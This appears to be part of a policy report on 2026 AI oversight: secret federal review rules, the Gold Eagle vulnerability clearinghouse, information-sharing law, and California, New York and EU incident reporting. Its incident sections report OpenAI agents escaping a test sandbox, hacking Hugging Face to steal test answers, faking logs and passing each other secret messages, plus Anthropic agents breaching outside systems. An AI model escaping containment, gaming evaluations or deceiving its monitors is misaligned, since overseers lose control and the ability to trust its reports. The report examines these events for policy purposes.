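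| Record | Pages | Stated grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, privileged communications |
| Draft executive order with discussion of legal authority, 24 May | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the same information-sharing law, confidential business information |

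None of the framework's text appears to have been published since, but the list shows that it is only seven pages long. Unless the framework has separate annexes or contracts, it cannot cover each of the six protections in much detail. The messages on the list identify partners "cleared" to use a covered model before release, and the first is dated a day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6. This supports the reports that officials approved the early customers rather than just being told their names.

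The government's national-security claim for the framework is hard to reconcile with what officials said in August. The executive order classifies the benchmark, not the framework. When Axios asked about the secrecy, a White House official replied that the government did not have to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. Officials may have classified the framework later, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely. If only some passages are classified, the government should be able to release the rest, but it says that no part can be separated for release. By early November, no court appeared to have ruled on that claim.

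The other grounds also look doubtful. The 2015 information-sharing law protects details of cyber threats and defenses that companies give the government, and procedures the government wrote do not obviously qualify. Privilege usually covers advice that officials exchange before a decision, and it is harder to apply to a finished document they have already discussed with a group of companies, though some presidential communications have broader protection.

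### Secret tests and secret rules

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. As with any published benchmark, developers could train their models on the questions. Publication could also reveal which kinds of attack the NSA knows about. A developer who knew the threshold could keep a model just below it on the tested tasks while the model remained just as dangerous on others.

This doesn't apply to most of the rules. An attacker gains nothing from reading how long a review lasts, which agencies take part, how a company can dispute a finding or what officials may do with the results. Congress, other developers and companies that might become trusted partners need to know all of these. The government could black out details such as where it stores models and still publish most of the seven-page document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to keep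 it private "baffling", according to Forlini. The White House has given no specific reason for withholding the rules as a whole.

The names of the trusted partners fall between the two. A list of organizations that hold an unreleased hacking tool would help a foreign intelligence service, and the government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists, which companies normally protect. But early access can give a bank or a software company a large advantage over competitors that don't have it. Publishing the selection criteria would let those competitors apply, and the government could release the names once the model is on general sale.

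## Sharing software flaws and threats through a federal clearinghouse

A bank that gets early access to a powerful model will probably use it to search its own software for flaws. Some of those flaws will be in code that thousands of other organizations also run, so the bank has to decide whom to tell. A developer may want to keep information about its models, such as a training method, secret for many years, but a software flaw needs to stay secret only until users have had a chance to install the fix.

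### Gold Eagle

In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The administration announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026. White House (2026) says it was already receiving reports by then, and lists the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as the agencies involved. The clearinghouse is housed in the Treasury, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

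Participation is voluntary, and officials have not named the companies. Anthropic has said it would take part. The White House statement mentions open-source software partners but not developers of open-source AI models. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that the group includes such developers, but the outlet may have misunderstood. Their inclusion would be notable because the review framework leaves open models out.

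The clearinghouse is supposed to stop several teams from scanning the same program while other programs go unscanned. It also confirms that reported flaws are real, ranks them by urgency and helps distribute repairs, but it cannot order a company to fix anything.

Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs with government support. Anyone can submit a report, according to the news site Cybersecurity Dive. As ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains, Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and removes duplicates, and reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE.

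Most of the experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that the scheme would do all this well. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who had also criticized the June order against Anthropic, said that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She thought the government could more realistically stop its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans. She also said that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, thought that confirming flaws had become less of a problem because companies now use models like Mythos more skillfully. Lorenc has a stake in the matter because Chainguard has its own program for coordinating repairs, but he also thought the government could help by telling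 people about a flaw and what to do about it.

Choosing the Treasury is harder to defend. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which gave the department an early interest in the subject. But researchers and software makers have dealt with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team for years, and Moussouris said the Treasury has neither those relationships nor the mission.

### A flaw in hospital software

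Suppose 900 hospitals use the same program to send dosage settings to infusion pumps. An engineer at one hospital group asks an AI model to examine the program. The model finds that anyone on the hospital's network can change a dose without a password by sending a specially formed message, and it writes code that exploits the flaw. The engineer reports the flaw through VINCE.

| Step | Who learns of the flaw | What a leak would do |
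|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The engineer, a few colleagues, and possibly the AI developer if it stores the conversation | Give attackers a working method before anyone has started on a defense |
| Report | The Carnegie Mellon analysts, CISA officials and the program's maker | The same, and a break-in at the database could expose many other flaws as well |
| Confirmation and ranking | Government and industry engineers who reproduce the attack | Give attackers a tested method and an official opinion of how much damage it can do |
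| Repair | The maker's programmers, and other companies if the flaw is in code they share | Reveal which other products have the same weakness |
| Advance notice | Suppliers and technicians who must prepare to install the repair | Start a race that most hospitals cannot yet win |
| Release | Everyone | The flaw is now public, and hospitals that have not installed the repair are exposed |

The engineer could also write directly to the program's maker, and most people who find flaws will probably do that. The clearinghouse is more useful if the flaw is in a shared component, because the maker of the pump program may not know who else uses that component. It could also help hospitals that cannot switch off their pumps for an update, for instance by advising them to disconnect the pumps from the rest of the network.

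A leak from the database would do the most damage, because an attacker would get many unrepaired flaws at once. Moussouris called such a store a "juicy target". A leak is probably most likely during the advance notice period, when many more people know about a flaw. But notifying fewer suppliers could leave some without a repair ready.

Even a perfect patch release leaves some hospitals exposed, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. The security company Mandiant reported in March that working attacks now come an average of seven days before the patch, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

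### The PHP leak

Roughly 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to find two flaws in PHP that could let a stranger take over a web server. PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying fault for two years but had not considered it urgent, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The maintainers had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers saying that turning the fault into an attack had been at the edge of human ability, and that AI models made it much easier.

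PHP's maintainers prepared fixes and gave them in advance to the companies that package PHP for users. They planned to publish on 22 October at 14:00 UTC. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarizes the PHP Foundation's account of what went wrong.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalog numbers spread on forums and social media, without technical details |
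| 19:30 | The PHP project announces that it will publish the repairs a day early |
| About 20:00 | Calif accidentally posts a video of its attack working and deletes it, but copies spread |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the repairs |
| 14:00 | The PHP project publishes the repairs |

A self-employed consultant who wanted to alert others was one of the first people to post the numbers. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the consultant says a contact had told them there was no embargo, and that the contact had heard this from someone else. The warning had thus passed through at least two people without the embargo attached. The post also gave the flaws' severity as 10 out of 10 instead of 9.2.

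Chainguard released the repair deliberately. Lorenc said he had first consulted other researchers and had made it available to everyone, not just customers. The video was already circulating, so he had some reason to think that secrecy was lost. But the PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the repair for more than six hours while most users had nothing to install. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that a large network creates the same risk when it switches on protective filters early, because anyone can send requests and see which ones it blocks. Fastly competes with companies that provide such filters, but the technical argument is sound.

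However, people could find the flaws without a leak. A second team did so independently in August, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Amazon recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the numbers spread. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned the method. As more people get capable models, several people will more often find the same flaw, and a long embargo will protect less.

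The damage was smaller than many had feared. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline, and Australia's cyber agency took down the site that carried its advice. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. The attack was hard to carry out on a real server because computers shuffle where they keep code in memory. A simpler flaw in a hospital program might be easier to exploit.

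CISA and the NSA issued alerts on the day of the release. According to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*, CISA later gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes, but could only encourage everyone else to do so. Press coverage of the response does not seem to mention Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse might have helped most earlier, by telling a tiny team that its two-year-old flaw had become urgent.

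The embargo depended on trust. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* describes the labels that security teams use to show who may see a warning, and acknowledges that they are not legally binding. A federal clearinghouse could add contracts and penalties, but those might deter the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source code.

### Legal cover for sharing

The hospital group's lawyers may worry more about lawsuits than about hackers. If patients were later harmed, a report showing that the group knew about the flaw would be useful evidence against it. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) includes a similar warning from a lawyer to banks that reports to Gold Eagle could expose them to regulators or lawsuits.

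The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lawyers often call CISA 2015, though it is separate from the agency with the same initials. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, says the Act gives companies protection from liability and an exemption from antitrust law when they share "cyber threat indicators", such as a description of a flaw or an attack, or "defensive measures", such as a repair. Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, adds that the government must treat commercial information as confidential. The Act also exempts shared indicators from FOIA.

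These protections cover only sharing. A company gets no immunity for writing bad software or leaving a known flaw unrepaired, so the hospital group could still face a lawsuit over the pumps.

Unlike the secrecy laws that protect a developer's documents, the Act also limits what officials may do with the information. They can use it for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, including preventing deaths and prosecuting certain crimes, but generally not to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities. The list does not include offensive hacking, but the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, and a company would have trouble finding out whether the agency had used its information only for the permitted purposes.

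Wiley advises companies unsure whether the Act covers their work with Gold Eagle to seek protection in contracts as well. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies have seen little detail about their protection. He thought this could make them reluctant to report a flaw before a fix exists, when a report would help most.

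### The Act's expiry dates

Congress gave the Act a life of ten years, and has since renewed it only for short periods.

| Period | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, with the renewal backdated to cover both gaps |
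| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under another stopgap law |

On 5 December 2026, the Act was in force but had six days left. The House has passed a defense bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations want the final version to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, reports that Senate leaders hope to pass the defense bill together with government funding before the deadline but have not yet released a text. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

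A White House official said that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the Act, but the first lapse suggests a milder effect. Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025) found that companies had continued to share threat information, though they had to reconsider the risks. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* also calls the effect limited. However, those companies were mostly continuing exchanges they already trusted. A hospital group sending its first report to a new program has no such exchange to continue, and it cannot count on Congress to backdate the next renewal.

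### Dangerous behavior by a model

The Act covers threats to computers and the information on them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* quotes the legal definition of a security vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a "security control", which protects information systems.

The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 would easily fall within the clearinghouse's scope, because an attacker could have used them to take control of a computer. The scope would not include a discovery that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, since no computer is under attack, or evidence that a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

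Jailbreaks are harder to classify. A filter that stops a model from writing attack code does protect computers, but those computers belong to other people, and the Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. A developer could reasonably argue that the Act covers Amazon's technique for getting past Fable 5's filters, but would have a weak case for a similar technique that produced advice on chemical weapons.

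When an AI agent breaks into another company's network, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, the details of the break-in should qualify for sharing. The reasons the model did it probably would not, although another developer might need them most. Those reasons might lie in the model's training. MeriTalk reports that the House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used for cybersecurity, but those provisions would not cover dangerous behavior in general.

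### Exchanges between rivals

Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An exchange of information can be evidence of such an agreement, or can itself harm competition if it helps companies predict each other's prices or products. Two AI developers that share details of a jailbreak run little antitrust risk. But if one mentions that worrying test results will delay its next model, and the other decides to wait too, customers get fewer products and a court might infer an agreement.

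The 2015 Act exempts exchanges of cyber threat information from antitrust law, but expressly excludes sharing prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit, in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The exemption should cover most information about vulnerabilities and threats when it involves attacks on computers. It does not cover a warning that a model has become dangerously good at biology, from which rivals also learn how far the company's research has progressed. Members can reduce the antitrust risk by describing the danger and leaving out the release date.

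Public statements can also lead to lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. The claim looks difficult to prove, because the subscribers must show an agreement, and executives can express the same opinion without having one. The law also generally protects asking the government for new rules. But even a weak lawsuit can lead a company's lawyers to cancel a useful meeting.

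Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The main argument for a waiver is that it would protect companies from private lawsuits. Regulators can issue guidance on what they consider lawful, but it does not bind a judge or stop a customer from suing for triple damages. The argument against a waiver is that "safety" could be interpreted broadly. Companies might use a broad waiver to jointly delay expensive products, or to agree on tests that a small competitor could not afford. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

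The history of cybersecurity offers some support for both positions. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies still wanted more certainty, and in 2015 Congress gave them an exemption limited to a fairly well-defined kind of information. Companies can easily describe a software flaw without disclosing their business plans, which they can't do when they discuss postponing a dangerous model. Guidance therefore seems the better start for most technical exchanges, and any agreement on timing would need explicit permission and government supervision.

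Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might provide that permission. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. It is one of four sections of the act that never expire. Officials would still have to show that an agreement on AI served national defense, and the 2023 reporting requirement was also weak on that point.

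### The Commerce Department's part

Trump did not give the Commerce Department a role in the clearinghouse, but its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains the National Vulnerability Database, which many organizations use once a flaw is public. Each flaw first gets a number in a shared catalog called CVE. NIST's analysts then add a severity score and a list of affected products, which security software uses to identify which machines need attention in a hospital, for example.

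This work takes time, and in 2024 thousands of entries piled up without analysis. NIST no longer analyzes every new entry and focuses on a narrower set, according to a social-media post collected on home.social's *#cisa*. The post is weak evidence, but the policy would make sense for a small team facing many flaws found by AI. It would also make the clearinghouse's ranking more important. A flaw in a program that only 900 hospitals use could go unanalyzed, and a technician who sorts updates by score might then install the fix for it last.

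The Commerce Department was supposed to have a larger part in a different body, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. The administration proposed it in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, with the Department of Homeland Security leading it in collaboration with Commerce's CAISI. Industries such as banking and health care already have centers like this, where companies warn each other about attacks. The new one would have spread warnings about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure.

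There is little public sign of the center. The Wilson Center's review of progress on the plan up to 27 August 2026 does not mention it, and could not publicly verify any progress on 33 of the 103 recommendations. Gold Eagle may have taken over some of the work, but its published tasks concern flaws in software, many of which AI models will find. A company that discovers a dangerous weakness in a model can tell the developer, CAISI or, if it is a member, the Frontier Model Forum, but none of the three has a public duty to warn the hospitals and banks that use the model.

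## Reports required by California, New York and the European Union

A developer that finds a dangerous weakness in one of its models has no routine duty to tell the federal government, but it may have to tell a state or the European Union. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The EU's AI Act is older than both and gives officials stronger powers. All three laws apply to companies that also work with CAISI voluntarily, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

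### The duties side by side

The California rules below come from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes the final version as closer to California's law than the first was. The European column includes the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary text that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, while Meta declined.

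| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Similar developers, for models developed or operated in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| What | A public safety framework, a public report on each new model, incident reports, and confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Much the same, plus a statement of ownership | A safety framework, a report on each model, incident reports, and documents that officials request |
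| To whom | The public and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |
| How fast | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Incidents within 72 hours | Incidents within 2 to 15 days under the Code; the model report by the time of release |
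| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| From | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum European fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum of $1 million for one violation. California's legislators cut that maximum from $10 million in late amendments, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). New York's fines also shrank during negotiations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

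New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is less strict than it appears because the period starts only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo on this point. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, so a developer that then takes three weeks to determine what happened could miss California's deadline but still meet New York's.

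New York's office has other advantages. It can write detailed rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. Large developers will also pay for the New York office's work, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first three require actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out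 in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York uses the same definition, as does Illinois, which passed its own law in 2026.

The first serious test of this definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran them with their safety filters off in a sandbox, a closed environment without general internet access. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its own models were responsible.

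On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The first three categories clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. The law's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to bring out deception. OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exclusion does not apply, although KQED suggests that it does.

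Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition, a greater risk of catastrophe, the hardest to satisfy. When they wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and left each other secret messages. These findings make the deception much clearer and Snow's answer harder to defend, although the state could still argue that stealing the answers to a test does not increase the risk of catastrophe.

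California might learn little even from a report of a qualifying incident. The form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. An official would still want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether OpenAI should have expected the escape given earlier incidents.

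Signatories to the European Code must report much more. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. The report covers the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and, as far as the company knows, the root cause. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the problem, and a final report within 60 days after that. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would easily count as a serious cybersecurity breach, if the Act applies to research at all.

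### Internal use and the power to test

California's summaries of internal use help fill a gap in CAISI's work, which concentrates on models that developers plan to release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models. The company decides what such an assessment involves. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only when they do an assessment, and assessments have no minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to do fewer or weaker ones. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat, because the developer must publish how it assesses internal risk and faces a fine for breaking its own framework.

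The summaries may never reach the federal government. SB 53 expressly lets the state forward incident reports and employees' reports to federal authorities, but the clause does not mention the summaries. The law also limits access to the summaries to staff with a specific need. CAISI or the NSA could probably make more use of a summary about an unreleased model than an emergency-services office could.

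Under the European Code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time the model goes on sale. The report describes the model's capabilities and expected uses, the risks the developer examined, the test results and safeguards, and the developer's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. It must also include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the main tests, so officials can check whether a reassuring score came from a serious test. California requires only summaries in the developer's public report.

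The AI Office can check a developer's account. Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through the developer's online interface or to the source code. It can use Article 92 when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A company that refuses access or gives misleading answers faces the 3% fine. The AI Office can thus compel answers, as BIS can, and test models, as CAISI does, although it still needs enough good engineers to do both.

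### Secrecy and employees

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from its Public Records Act, so officials can withhold them without proving that a particular page contains a trade secret. The state emergency office (Cal OES) has a page for the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, which links to a confidential portal where developers and members of the public can file reports. From 2027, the office must publish yearly totals and other anonymized information about incidents. In documents they publish themselves, developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

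New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and company records if their release would cause substantial competitive injury. This test resembles the one the Supreme Court rejected for federal records in 2019, and it gives developers less certainty than an outright exemption would.

Article 78 of the EU Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. FOIA's Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act do not require deletion. Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed an agreement to protect it. Under such an agreement, American officials could learn what US companies had told the Commission.

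SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the employee who made a report each month on what the company has done, and inform their directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

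The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that this leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most other staff, and that the law is unclear about what a successful plaintiff can win. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a faked test result can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but may not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law.

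New York dropped whistleblower protection from the final RAISE Act, so employees there must rely on the state's labor law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of specific dangers to public safety. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects contractors and former employees, but would probably give little practical help to someone whose employer is in San Francisco.

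### What the California law has produced

SB 53 has produced public documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework before the law took effect, and developers can meet the requirement to report on each model through the system cards that most of them already issued. Compliance with the confidential reporting requirements is harder to judge, because the state has not yet had to publish any totals. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee responsible, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

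According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group made the first public accusation in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety framework. OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

After the Hugging Face attack, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and sent OpenAI a subpoena. On 16 November he sued the company, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair-competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither claim depends on SB 53's list of incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab had found, and that it had been open about its own investigation.

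The complaint suggests that a narrow reporting duty can miss many incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI allegedly told investigators of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents during tests, but had made only 27 of them public, or roughly a third. Most of the 80 cases were probably not successful attacks, and no court has examined the claim.

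Bonta says his subpoena did not get much more out of the company. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he dismisses the answers as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to disclose as little as it can. Engineers writing a routine report might be franker, especially if the law kept the report confidential and limited its use in court.

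OpenAI asked California in August to expand SB 53, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It had earlier opposed the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). An expanded law would also bind competitors that had not disclosed similar incidents, so the request served OpenAI's interests as well as the state's.

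### The Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the European Commission on the summer's incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to take effect within days, which may have encouraged the companies to come forward.

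In October, on the advice of its panel of scientific experts, the AI Office sent both companies formal questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It also asked whether the breaches had affected organizations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

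The main legal dispute is whether the Act covers models still in testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during tests, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose in order to gather data, and a model's escape hardly fits that definition.

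The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale and use. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already begun supplying to customers, so the exemption seems not to cover it. But OpenAI says an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and its lawyers have a much stronger case that the exemption covers that model.

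Another problem is that the attack took place between 9 and 13 July, according to Hugging Face's records, about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission might have to rely on later failures, such as an agent's alleged escape from an OpenAI sandbox on 20 September. But it can ask questions without first proving a violation, so the investigations could produce useful information even if they never lead to a fine.

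### The federal response

On 11 December 2025, after California's law had passed but before it took effect, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might force developers to disclose or report information in violation of the First Amendment. He also told the department to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws, as far as federal law allowed.

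Commerce thus had to criticize state reporting duties while its own testing center depended on voluntary reports. But being on Commerce's list does not invalidate a law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that the order does not itself preempt, or override, state law, and that developers should assume they still have to comply. Preemption normally requires an act of Congress or a rule from an agency that Congress has given that power.

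Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override state ones. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general had objected to the commission's earlier inquiry into preempting state AI laws (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Before that, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose preemption in a defense bill (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

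The First Amendment argument is that the government may not force people to speak, just as it may not silence them. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising under a lenient test. But in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's reporting laws. One made social-media companies explain how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The other made online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. The court found that this second law likely violated the First Amendment, even though businesses had to give the assessments only to the state, on request, and not to the public.

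SB 53's incident reports look fairly safe under these decisions, because they state facts about accidents, as a factory's injury reports do. The summaries of internal risk and the published frameworks are more open to challenge, because they require a company to give its opinion of a danger. The state can answer that it is asking about weapons, hacking and loss of control, not about which lawful opinions a company should publish. xAI made a related argument against another California law, which requires disclosure of training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" in a suit described in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That objection is weaker against SB 53, which lets companies redact trade secrets and file the most sensitive reports confidentially.

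### One federal channel

There is a strong case for reporting to a single federal office. A developer would have to follow only one definition and meet one deadline, and fewer agencies would hold descriptions of its weaknesses. Federal specialists could also compare a report with classified information about foreign hackers. Arnold and Llerena, who favor broader reporting, accept that states often lack the expertise and political legitimacy to handle national-security matters. Newsom has also called for national rules, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

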